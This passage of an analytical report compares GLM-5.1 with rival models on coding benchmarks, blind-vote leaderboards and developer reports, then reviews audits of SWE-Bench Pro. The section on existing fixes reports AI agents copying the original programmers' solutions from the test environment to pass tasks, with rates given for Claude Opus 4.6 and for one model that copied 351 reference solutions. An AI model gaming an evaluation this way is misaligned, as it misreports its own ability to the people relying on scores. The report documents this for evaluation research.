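| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE Atlas | 30.0 | 33.3 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-rebench | 65.3 | 58.4 | −6.9 |

The developer's harness usually helped, but not on SWE-rebench. The SWE-rebench team explains that Codex and Claude Code sometimes ask a question or wait for confirmation, and the run can end without a patch because no user is there to answer. In normal use a person would reply, so these two negative results probably understate how useful the products are.

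GPT-5.4's 22.5-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is by far the largest in the table. It affects Z.ai's three-benchmark average because that average uses GPT-5.4's Codex score.

### Outside results that include GLM-5.1

The cloud company Nebius runs *SWE-rebench*, which collects new tasks from open-source projects and tests every model in the same harness. Nebius says it keeps the harness fixed partly because prompts and tools affect scores. Vals AI and the startup Datacurve both used mini-swe-agent to test the four models, Vals AI on the older SWE-bench Verified and Datacurve on its own benchmark, *DeepSWE*.

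Two other comparisons used less uniform setups. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, all four models ran with Terminus-2, but Vals AI tested GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the benchmark's own team tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. *CodeAgentBench* (2026) covers only GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4, each in a different harness.

| Benchmark | Harness | Tasks | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Margin for each score, in points |
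|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | Its own | 57 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 65.3 | 62.3 | ±13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-swe-agent | 500 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 78.8 | ±4 |
| DeepSWE | mini-swe-agent | 113 | 18 | 56 | 28 | 10 | ±6 to ±9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus-2 | 89 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 63.8 | 70.8 | ±10 |
| CodeAgentBench | OpenCode for GLM-5.1, Codex for GPT-5.4 | 151 | 24.3 | 30.0 | none | none | ±7 |

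The margins are approximate 95% confidence intervals that account for the limited number of tasks. Some leaderboards publish much smaller margins. For example, SWE-rebench gives GLM-5.1 a standard error of 0.74 points, but that only measures how much the score varied across repeated runs of the same 57 tasks.

**SWE-rebench** can't rank the four models. Their scores span only three points, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Gemini, which is less than two tasks, and GPT-5.4 ran at only medium effort. The tasks date from February 2026, before the release of GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4, so both models could have seen the solutions in training, and their scores would count as possibly contaminated under SWE-rebench's rule. GLM-5 scored 62.8%, practically the same as GLM-5.1, so SWE-rebench doesn't show the improvement that Z.ai measured on its three coding benchmarks.

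On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.1 scored 5.0 points higher than GLM-5. Vals AI divided the tasks by how long they would take a person. GLM-5.1 did as well as its rivals on tasks under 15 minutes, solving 89%. Most of its deficit came from tasks of 15 minutes to an hour, where it solved 73%, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 4.6, 76% for GPT-5.4 and 78% for Gemini. Overall, it solved 12 fewer tasks than Gemini and nine fewer than each of the other two, and gaps of that size could be due to chance.

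CodeAgentBench is closer to Z.ai's own test because its 151 tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro. It appears on the personal GitHub page of the user suyoumo, who lists no institution there. Each agent had three attempts at every task. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 136 of its 453 attempts and GLM-5.1 in 110. GPT-5.4 solved 55 tasks at least once, compared with 45 for GLM-5.1, and solved 35 tasks all three times, compared with 27 for GLM-5.1.

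GPT-5.4 leads by 5.7 points, but the margin of error is about nine points if the two models' results are independent. The difference in harness further weakens this evidence. On the same leaderboard, DeepSeek's V4 Flash succeeded in 25.8% of attempts in OpenCode and 8.4% in another harness. The scores are also all low. GPT-5.4 scored 30.0% in Codex, compared with the 54.7% that CAIS measured on the full public set, so these tasks may be unusually hard, or the grading may have differed.

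### DeepSWE and longer tasks

DeepSWE is the only test in the table that clearly separates the models. Datacurve wrote the test's 113 tasks from scratch for 91 open-source projects, so a model can't have learned the solutions from the projects' public histories. In one task, the agent has to extend a library called etree with functions for comparing, patching and merging XML documents.

By Datacurve's count, DeepSWE's reference solutions average 668 lines of code, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro. Its prompts are also less than half as long as SWE-Bench Pro's. The automated tests check what the software does and are meant to accept any valid implementation.

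GPT-5.4 solved the equivalent of 63 tasks per run, Claude Opus 4.6 about 32, GLM-5.1 about 20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 11. GPT-5.4's 38-point lead over GLM-5.1 is more than six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The order of the other three is less certain. If each model always passed or always failed a given task, GLM-5.1's ten-point deficit to Claude and eight-point lead over Gemini would both be just inside the margin of error. But results varied between runs, so the actual margins of error are somewhat smaller and the order is probably right.

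GLM-5.1 was not the best open-weight model here either. Kimi K2.6, which came out two weeks after GLM-5.1's weights, scored 24%. MiniMax M3 scored 20% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 19%, both too close to GLM-5.1's score to rank them against it.

Part of GLM-5.1's low score may come from its shorter context limit. According to Epoch AI, a run counts as a failure if the model runs out of context or time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than GLM-5.1 despite having about five times its context limit, so context can't be the main reason for every low score.

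VentureBeat reports that DeepSWE has few bug-finding or restructuring tasks and none in C++ or Java, and that Datacurve has commercial interests. But the company published the tasks and the full records of the runs, so others can check them. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, Artificial Analysis has since replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices.

GLM-5.1 cost much less per token than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. These tests still cast doubt on whether it was the cheaper option overall, because the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses.

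| Average cost per task | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | $0.46 | $0.80 | $1.22 | $0.78 |
| SWE-rebench | $0.76 | $0.63 | $1.12 | $0.66 |
| DeepSWE | $7.46 | $4.38 | $5.39 | $1.84 |

GLM-5.1 was the cheapest of the four to run on SWE-bench Verified and the most expensive on DeepSWE. On SWE-rebench, it cost more per task than GPT-5.4 despite its lower price per token, because it used 2.2 million tokens per task and GPT-5.4 used about 0.8 million.

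### The three-benchmark average with outside scores

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the version Z.ai used, GPT-5.4 scored 76.0% in Codex and 55.1% in Terminus-2. This 20.9-point gap is much larger than GPT-5.3-Codex's, which was 8.6 points in the same comparison and 12.6 based on the scores in Google DeepMind's data sheet. Using GPT-5.4's Terminus-2 score in Z.ai's three-benchmark average lowers the model's average from 58.0 to 51.4. GPT-5.4 would then rank fourth and GLM-5.1 second.

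However, GLM-5.1 scored lower in outside tests than Z.ai reported. Vals AI measured 56.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminus-2, while Z.ai lists 62.0% for that version. The official leaderboard from Terminal-Bench (2026) lists GLM-5.1 at 58.7% in Claude Code. Z.ai had reported 69.0% with Claude Code on version 2.0. *update bench* (zRzRzRzRzRzRzR, 2026), an edit to the model card, had raised that figure from 66.5%.

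Speed could explain some of the shortfall, because Terminal-Bench limits the time for each task. GLM-5.1 took almost 16 minutes per task in Vals AI's run, more than twice as long as Gemini. A faster connection to the model or a longer time limit might have raised GLM-5.1's score.

Averaging the Terminus-2 scores from the table of outside results with Z.ai's figures for the other two benchmarks gives 57.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, 52.8 for Gemini, 52.7 for GLM-5.1 and 51.3 for GPT-5.4. GLM-5.1 is third again, but the last three models are within 1.5 points of each other. Gemini's place is also uncertain. An archived Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists it at 65.6% with Terminus-2, about five points lower than Vals AI's figure, and using that score would put GLM-5.1 second.

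GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 were also both tested in Claude Code on version 2.1. Claude scored 70.1% and GLM-5.1 scored 58.7%, a gap of about ten tasks. Anthropic built that harness for Claude, but Claude still led by 6.9 points in Terminus-2.

### How far open models are behind

Z.ai's next models improved quickly on long tasks. GLM-5.1 scored 18% on the first version of DeepSWE. On version 1.1, GLM-5.2 scored 46.2% and GLM-5.3 scored 66.9%, according to Z.ai's figures in 凤凰网's *智谱正式发布GLM-5.3* (2026), a Chinese news report. The change of version probably explains little of the difference, since GPT-5.5 scored 70% on the first version and 67% on version 1.1, according to a copy of the leaderboard that theanonymousone (2026) posted in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*.

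TechNode reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that Z.ai attributes the gain to the later stages of training. The company said it had used dozens of times as many practice environments for long tasks. The low DeepSWE score in the spring therefore did not reflect a fixed limit of open-weight models, or even of one base model.

One measure of the gap between open and closed models is how long an open model takes to match a closed one. GLM-5.3, released on 14 August 2026, matched the DeepSWE score of GPT-5.5, released in late April, so it lagged by a little under four months on that test. In Vals AI's run of Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.3 scored 71.5%, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was almost six months older. GPT-5.5 scored 76.4%.

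The gap in points depends even more on the test. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.3 scored 95.4% and Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0%, but that benchmark had become too easy to separate the best models. On the much harder Terminal-Bench 3.0, GLM-5.2 passed 5.1% of tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed 34.4%. Z.ai later reported that GLM-5.3 passed 28.3%.

By late 2026, Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K3.1 Pro had a higher score on DeepSWE 1.1 than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 75.5% to 74.3% (LLM Reference, *DeepSWE 1.1*, 2026). Both scores are self-reported and come from different harnesses, so this 1.2-point lead has the same weakness as GLM-5.1's lead in April. Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis' scores, which come from a common set of tests, and estimated in December 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

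## Blind votes and hands-on reports from developers

GLM-5.1 got its best independent result on Arena's Code leaderboard, where people vote without knowing which models they are judging. In April 2026 it ranked third, effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.6 and well ahead of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the voters were comparing web pages and small web applications, and several developers who used GLM-5.1 in their own work found that its output broke down in long sessions.

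### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena, formerly LMArena, is a company that ranks AI models by public vote. In its Code Arena, a user enters a task, such as "Build a markdown editor with dark mode", and two unnamed models each build it. Arena says the models create and edit files through tool calls, and that both applications then run live so the user can try them before voting. Voters judge whether each application works, how easy it is to use, how closely it matches the request and how good it looks. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company filters out votes in which a model revealed its identity and votes from users with abnormal voting patterns.

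The tasks involve building front ends, the parts of websites and applications that people see and click on. Since February 2026, Arena has split them into single-page HTML tasks and multi-file applications built with the React library. In May, after analysing more than 250,000 prompts, it added separate rankings for categories including marketing pages, data displays, consumer products, games and simulations. Until 28 July, Arena had no leaderboard for full-stack applications, which also need a server and usually a database.

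Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes how votes became scores on an earlier version of this leaderboard. The method is the Bradley-Terry model, which finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes at once. On the scale familiar from chess (Elo), a model with a lead of *d* points should win this share of votes, leaving ties aside:

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Claude Opus 4.6 led GLM-5.1 by 12 points without extended reasoning and by 18 points with it. On the Elo scale, those leads correspond to Claude winning 51.7% and 52.6% of the votes between the two models. Out of 100 votes, Claude would get about three to five more than GLM-5.1.

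### The standing in April

These are the Arena (2026) ratings from 9 April, the day GLM-5.1 joined the leaderboard. The last column shows the formula's result for these ratings, with a 95% range that assumes the rating errors are independent.

| Model | Rating | Votes | GLM-5.1's expected share of votes against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 1,548 ± 11 | 4,015 | 47% (44% to 51%) |
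| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,542 ± 10 | 4,841 | 48% (45% to 51%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 1,530 ± 20 | 1,046 | |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,457 ± 17 | 1,485 | 60% (57% to 64%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,456 ± 9 | 5,819 | 60% (57% to 63%) |

Arena put GLM-5.1's rank somewhere between first and fourth. The 12-point gap between GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 means the higher-rated model should win about 51.7% of votes between them. Telling that from an even split would take about 3,200 votes, even if people compared only those two models. GLM-5.1 had about a third as many votes across all its opponents.

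GLM-5.1's leads over GPT-5.4 and Gemini are too large to be chance. The result for GPT-5.4 is surprising, because it solved three times as many tasks as GLM-5.1 on DeepSWE. An unfamiliar harness doesn't explain the result, since Arena ran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's own Codex. But Arena used the medium and high effort settings, while OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro score came from the higher "xhigh" setting.

GLM-5.1 was also 91 points ahead of GLM-5, enough to win about 63% of votes between them. GLM-5 had only matched the rating of its predecessor, GLM-4.7, so voters saw a much bigger improvement in April's GLM-5.1 than in February's GLM-5.

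The evidence is much thinner for the single-page HTML tasks alone. Five days later, Arena again ranked GLM-5.1 third on these tasks, at 1,530, but with a margin of error of 47 points because it had only 191 votes. Gemini was at 1,497, close enough that the order could easily have been reversed. Most of the evidence for GLM-5.1's overall rating therefore came from the React applications.

### How long third place lasted

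GLM-5.1 had lost third place by mid-June at the latest. Claude Opus 4.7 joined Arena's leaderboard on 17 April, and its reasoning version had a score of 1,567 on 5 June. That day's list of the best models for their price included Qwen3.7-Max (1,537) and MiniMax M3 (1,528) but not GLM-5.1.

GLM-5.2 then entered in second place, 29 points above Claude Opus 4.7, according to LMArena (2026). On 19 June, Claude Fable 5 had an Arena score of 1,654 and GLM-5.2 had 1,593. With those three models above it, GLM-5.1 could have ranked fourth at best.

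Early ratings can also change quite a bit. MiniMax M3 dropped 23 points between 5 and 19 June, and a drop of that size in April would have put GLM-5.1 behind Anthropic's cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was rated 1,521. In May, Arena also began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests, and warned that some scores would shift as it added votes from older chats.

Votes on another site, Design Arena, provide some evidence that GLM-5.1 is good at web design. Gizmochina (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 ranked first there in June for web pages made in a single round, five places above GLM-5.1. This suggests GLM-5.1 was around sixth, still a strong result for an open-weight model.

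### What voters notice and what they miss

Automatic tests can check that a markdown editor makes text between asterisks bold, but they can't easily check whether the dark theme is pleasant to read or whether this is the kind of editor the user had in mind. Voters can judge both, and a vote could also have given some kind of score to the unscored desktop in Z.ai's eight-hour demonstration.

Votes also test how well a model fills in the details of a vague request. On SWE-Bench Pro, a person has already listed the requirements and often the exact function names. A request like "Build a markdown editor with dark mode" leaves nearly everything open, so the model has to guess what the user wants, and the user decides whether it guessed well.

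The main weakness of blind votes is that they can miss hidden faults. If an editor loses the user's text whenever the page reloads, a voter who never reloads the page won't find out. Hugging Face's *BigCodeArena* (2025) points out that people can easily tell whether code looks right, but have to run and test it to find out whether it handles unusual cases. Code Arena lets voters run the result, but someone who tries two applications for a few minutes is unlikely to check as much as a project's test suite would.

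Voters don't have to maintain the code either, so an attractive page can win votes even if its code is tangled and hard to change. Building a new web page also doesn't show whether a model can find the right four files in a large, unfamiliar project, which is much of the difficulty in SWE-Bench Pro. *The Future of Live Coding Evaluations* argues that Code Arena largely measures a model's design taste in web development. It proposes letting developers compare agents on their own codebases, inside their usual editor.

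This probably explains much of why GPT-5.4 did so well on DeepSWE but much worse with Arena's voters. A model can be good at making correct changes to complicated software without making the web pages people like best. Arena's result is more relevant to someone choosing a model to prototype a website, and DeepSWE's is more relevant to someone maintaining a large application.

### Drawings and games

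Simon Willison tests new models by asking them to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, an image written in code. The model has to place the wheels, frame and bird using coordinates, without seeing the picture as it writes. Willison thought GLM-5.1's drawing was excellent and possibly the best yet from an open-weight model.

GLM-5.1 had also added an animation that Willison hadn't asked for, which broke the picture. The wheels turned and the clouds moved, but the pelican ended up as a small blob in the top left corner. Willison reported the problem but named the wrong corner. GLM-5.1's reply repeated that mistake but correctly explained that the animation was overriding the instruction that positioned the bird, and its next version worked. Willison then tried a reader's suggestion, an opossum on an electric scooter. The result was again very good, except that the eyes sometimes fell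 off the face when the animal blinked.

These are only two drawings, and Willison didn't present them as a ranking. They fit the Arena result, since both depend on code whose output looks good. The pelican also had an obvious fault, which GLM-5.1 could fix once a person described it.

Gert Labs tested GLM-5.1 more systematically. Its benchmark has hundreds of environments, many of them games, in which a model either makes the moves itself or writes a program to play. Some tasks allow only one answer, while others let the model use tools and improve its work. Gert Labs found GLM-5.1 competitive with the leading models in both formats. In early results, GLM-5.1 did better on the single-answer tasks, though Z.ai's model card had led Gert Labs to expect the opposite.

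Gert Labs suspected a decline over long sessions, and also that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.1 too heavily on standard tools and benchmarks. Gert Labs' harness deliberately uses custom tools that change, so a model trained on one familiar set has to adapt. If that training is the reason, GLM-5.1 may do better in common products such as Claude Code than in a company's in-house system. Gert Labs had not tested either explanation separately.

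Another tester in the same Hacker News discussion, XCSme, found that GLM-5.1 did worse than GLM-5, both at medium reasoning and with reasoning off. XCSme guessed that Z.ai had weakened the new model's general ability by tuning it for coding and agent work. Z.ai's own results, however, show little change in general reasoning.

### Long sessions and Z.ai's explanation

Many developers on Hacker News liked GLM-5.1 for everyday coding. One, clark1013, had used it instead of GPT-5.4 for a few days without trouble. Another, alex7o, thought it wrote much better TypeScript than Claude Opus or Codex. But maxdo said it was worse in practice than other open models and accused Z.ai of training for benchmarks.

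The most specific complaints were about long sessions. In the coding tool OpenCode, bigyabai found that GLM-5.1 was likely to start writing gibberish after about 128,000 tokens, and that compacting the session, which replaces its history with a summary, fixed the problem. unicornfinder, a subscriber to Z.ai's Pro plan, replied that the model was excellent up to around 100,000 tokens and unusable beyond that. RickHull, on the cheaper Lite plan, described answers that went in circles and contained stray Chinese characters. But alex7o had taken several sessions past 200,000 tokens without any failure.

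These reports come from people who chose to comment, so they can't show how common the fault was. Still, independent users described similar symptoms at similar lengths, so there was probably a real problem. The fault could have been in the model or in the servers that ran it.

In a technical post published on 30 April, *Scaling Pain* (2026), Z.ai blamed the servers for garbled text, repetition and rare characters in the output of its GLM-5 models. According to the summary in *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, engineers couldn't reproduce the faults under normal conditions. When they simulated the heavy load on the live service, three to five requests in every 10,000 produced faulty output.

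The main cause was a memory management bug. As a model reads a session, the server stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for every new word. Z.ai used one group of chips to read the input and another to write the reply. When the system cancelled a request, the writing group could reassign that request's memory to a new one while the reading group was still sending data for the old one. The model then based the new reply on a mixture of data from both requests.

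Z.ai made the writing group wait for confirmation before it reused the memory, which cut the rate of faulty output by at least 70%. It also fixed a bug that let the chips start a calculation before the stored data had finished loading.

Part of the system drafts tokens ahead of time, and the main model normally accepts some and rejects others. Z.ai used the acceptance rate to catch remaining errors. If the main model rejects almost all the drafts, the output is probably garbled, and if it accepts almost all of them, it is probably repeating itself. The service now stops the reply in either case.

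This explanation accounts for some of the complaints. A coding agent sends a new request after every tool call, so a rare error can still affect many sessions. At four errors per 10,000 requests, a session of 500 requests has an 18% chance of at least one. However, that rate doesn't explain why the model would regularly become unusable at 100,000 tokens, unless errors were far more common in long requests. The model itself may have caused some of the decline.

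Running the same weights on another company's servers, in sessions of increasing length, would help separate the two causes. Users who followed unicornfinder's advice were compacting their sessions at 100,000 tokens, which is half of GLM-5.1's advertised limit and a tenth of what its three rivals accept.

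## Audits of SWE-Bench Pro

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.1's score of 58.4%, OpenAI was recommending SWE-Bench Pro to other developers as their coding test. By October 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn that recommendation after judging about 30% of the public tasks faulty, and a team that included Scale AI, the benchmark's maker, had repaired or removed two-thirds of them. GLM-5.1 led GPT-5.4 by about five tasks, so the faults could have changed which model scored higher if they affected one slightly more than the other.

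### The benchmark's standing in April 2026

OpenAI announced in February that it had stopped reporting scores on the older SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The benchmark was also contaminated, meaning that models had seen some of its tasks or solutions in training.

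To measure contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task over up to 15 turns. All three had memorized details of some tasks. For example, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task when given a short excerpt from the task description.

The same check found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI therefore recommended the benchmark, though it acknowledged that the benchmark was imperfect. The check didn't cover GLM-5.1 or any of the three models Z.ai compared it with, so it can't show how much of the benchmark those four models had memorized.

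### OpenAI's audit of the tasks

In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a closer look at the tasks themselves. An automatic filter checked each task's instructions, its tests and some models' attempts to solve it. The filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways.

In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task. They could open the project's code, run the tests and study how models had failed. This helped them judge whether a programmer could reasonably infer an unstated requirement from nearby code. OpenAI repeated each investigation several times, and a researcher made the final decision. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

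In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task. They formed their own view from the problem statement, tests and reference solution before looking at the automatic analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%, or roughly 220 tasks. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken tasks among them would raise the total.

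OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. One is overly strict tests, which require a particular implementation that the task didn't specify. VentureBeat describes a task in which the original programmer had reorganised a small internal function. One agent wrote the same logic directly into the code that needed it. The agent's code worked, but the tests failed because they checked for the function by name.

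Underspecified prompts leave out behaviour that the tests check. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions say that if the program can't read an application's name, it should use the name of the application's folder. Two agents followed this instruction and got "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample", but the instructions didn't mention removing ".app".

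Low-coverage tests check too little, so unfinished work can pass. Another task was to add a cache (a store of recent results), but its tests checked only error handling, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

A misleading prompt asks for something different from what the tests require. In a task from Open Library, the project in the earlier BookWorm example, the description called for one space but the hidden test expected two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. An agent that followed the description exactly would fail.

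Low-coverage tests raise scores, while the other three faults mostly lower them. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Most of the faults therefore probably made models' scores lower than they should have been.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers. It had a commercial reason to criticise the benchmark, since GPT-5.5 trailed Claude Opus 4.8 on it by 10.6 points. But reviewers outside OpenAI also found many faults.

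### How often the grading was wrong

Datacurve, the startup behind DeepSWE, had already audited SWE-Bench Pro in May. It measured how often the tests wrongly passed or failed an agent's work, whereas OpenAI counted faulty tasks. Datacurve picked 30 tasks at random and had ten model configurations attempt each one three times. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem.

VentureBeat reports that SWE-Bench Pro's tests passed wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and failed correct ones 24% of the time. On DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve had an interest in showing that DeepSWE, its benchmark, was better, and its AI judge could also make mistakes. The sample was only 30 tasks, and one faulty task could produce up to 30 wrong verdicts, so a different sample might have given quite different rates.

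The two error rates add up to about a third, which is also the share of all attempts that VentureBeat says got a wrong verdict. They therefore seem to be percentages of all attempts. If *p* is a model's resolve rate, *a* the percentage of attempts wrongly passed and *r* the percentage wrongly failed, then the percentage of attempts that were actually correct is

*p* − *a* + *r*.

At Datacurve's average error rates, GLM-5.1 would have solved 58.4 − 8.5 + 24 = 73.9% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 would have solved 73.2%. GLM-5.1 stays ahead by 0.7 points because the calculation uses the same error rates for both models. If the tests had wrongly failed GPT-5.4 in 25% of attempts instead of 24%, its corrected score would be 74.2%, higher than GLM-5.1's.

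### Existing fixes within the agents' reach

Some test setups left the original programmers' fixes where an agent could find them. An agent that copies a fix gets full credit without showing that it could solve the problem.

Datacurve found this behaviour mainly in Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 copied the existing fix in more than 12% of the attempts reviewed, and these attempts made up about a quarter of its passes. Gemini models did so about 1% of the time and GPT-5.4 never did. VentureBeat gives no figure for GLM-5.1.

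It would be wrong to subtract a full quarter of Claude's passes, about 105 tasks, from its score in Z.ai's table. The source of that score is unknown, so the agent may not have had access to the fixes. Claude might also have solved many of those tasks without help. In the April test by CAIS, which blocked access to existing fixes, Claude Opus 4.6 came within a point of its score in Z.ai's table. CAIS warned that its safeguards might be incomplete, but the result suggests that Claude's score didn't depend heavily on copying.

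The effects were much larger in two other cases. Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the reference solution word for word in 351 of the tasks it passed. After they blocked access, the model passed only 237 of those tasks.

They also report a result from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark that another team published in September. When one model could no longer access the fixes, 186 of its passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. If that test covered all 731 tasks, the model's score fell by 23.4 percentage points, about five times the gap between the first and last models in Z.ai's April table.

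The known settings of Z.ai's own run don't establish whether GLM-5.1 could access existing fixes. If it had copied the fix in just 1% of tasks, that could account for up to seven passes, more than its lead over GPT-5.4.

In June, Artificial Analysis replaced a hard selection of SWE-Bench Pro tasks with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index, which ranks models paired with harnesses. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records the change without explaining it. According to The Decoder, the company dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models had copied solutions.

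The change altered the order at the top, as GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. Copying may explain part of that gap, but DeepSWE also has longer tasks and different grading.

In October, Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE as well, with a test of whether a project's maintainers would accept the agent's change. It now gives no credit on that test or its command-line test for attempts in which the agent looked up an existing solution.

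### The repaired benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro V2

Scale AI and Reflection AI released SWE-Bench Pro V2 in October 2026. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 public tasks, not just those that a filter flagged. AI agents compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution. Separately, a language model read failed attempts by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 and decided whether the agent or the task was at fault. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking the problems these audits found.

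The engineers could correct instructions, but they didn't weaken a test to match the instructions. When they rewrote an instruction, another engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution wrote code from the new text. They kept the revision only if that code passed the hidden tests. The team later reviewed the whole set again and made further corrections, mostly to the instructions and grading files.

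In total, they repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, which left 642. They counted each task under its main fault.

| Fault | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading program or test environment | 228 | 19 | Lowers them |
| Requirement missing from the instructions | 119 | 22 | Lowers them |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Lowers them |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Raises them |
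| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Raises them |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

Not all of these 480 tasks produced wrong verdicts. For 223 of them, the only individual change was to the grading files, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of all the project's tests. Some of the 15 repaired tasks in the "other" row needed only clearer wording.

Some grading faults did affect strong solutions. The old grading program couldn't add its tests if the agent had changed one of the same test data files, even when the change was part of a correct solution. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs this way on the original benchmark and none after the repair.

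Missing instructions could also make a task almost impossible. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every configuration they had tried on the old version had failed 18 of them, while all the leading systems solved 15 of the 27 after the repairs.

Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, solved 99.4% of the V2 tasks, failing four. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 solved 95.6% in mini-swe-agent, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% in Codex. On 51 selected hard tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0% and GLM-5.3 scored 84.3%.

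None of the four April models appears in the V2 results. In October, the leaderboard for the original benchmark by Deng and colleagues still showed the old scores for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GLM-5.3's 95.6% can't show how much the repairs would have raised GLM-5.1's score, because the model, the tasks and the grading all changed.

### How many tasks are doubtful

Two other reviews give their own counts. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read the instructions and tests for every task and rate, from 1 to 4, how likely the tests were to reject a reasonable correct solution. It counted a task's tests as too strict only if both models rated them at least 3.

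Aggarwal and Hu checked the method on tasks that people had already reviewed. It detected 78% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to have overly strict tests. It also wrongly flagged 4% of sound tasks on SWE-bench Verified, the only benchmark where they could measure that rate.

*One to More, More to One* (2026), a study of how to train coding agents, used a stricter standard for removing tasks and dropped one only if someone had published specific evidence that it was flawed. This removed 113 tasks and left 618, a set named Pro-618. In three of the removed tasks, even the reference solution failed the grading when run by itself.

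| Review | What it counted | Tasks | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One to More, More to One* | Tasks with published evidence of a fault | 113 | 15% |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Broken tasks | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Broken tasks | 249 | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tasks with overly strict tests | 258 | 35% |
| Dan and colleagues | Tasks repaired or removed | 480 | 66% |

The reviews used different definitions, so some disagreement is expected. OpenAI's estimate of about 220 tasks is a reasonable middle figure and is more than 40 times GLM-5.1's lead over GPT-5.4.

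### Could the faults have changed the April order?

Faulty tasks don't change the ranking if they affect every model equally. Suppose 219 tasks, or 30% of the benchmark, were impossible and both GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 failed all of them. On the remaining 512 tasks, GLM-5.1 would have scored 83.4% and GPT-5.4 82.4%. Both scores would be much higher, but GLM-5.1 would still lead by five tasks.

The order can change if the models did differently on the doubtful tasks. Let *g* be the number of these that GLM-5.1 passed and *o* the number that GPT-5.4 passed. GLM-5.1's lead on the sound tasks is then

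5 − (*g* − *o*).

If GLM-5.1 passed six more of the doubtful tasks than GPT-5.4, then GPT-5.4 was one task ahead on the sound ones. A six-task lead on the doubtful tasks could easily happen by luck. If the models had different results on only 30 of them, and each was equally likely to favor either model, GLM-5.1 would lead by at least six nearly one time in five. GPT-5.4 could just as easily have done better on the doubtful tasks, in which case GLM-5.1's lead on the sound ones would be larger than five.

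GLM-5.1's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is less fragile than its lead over Claude Opus 4.6. The order of GLM-5.1 and Gemini would reverse only if GLM-5.1 had passed at least 32 more doubtful tasks than Gemini. GLM-5.1 leads Opus by only eight tasks, so a difference of nine would be enough to reverse their order.

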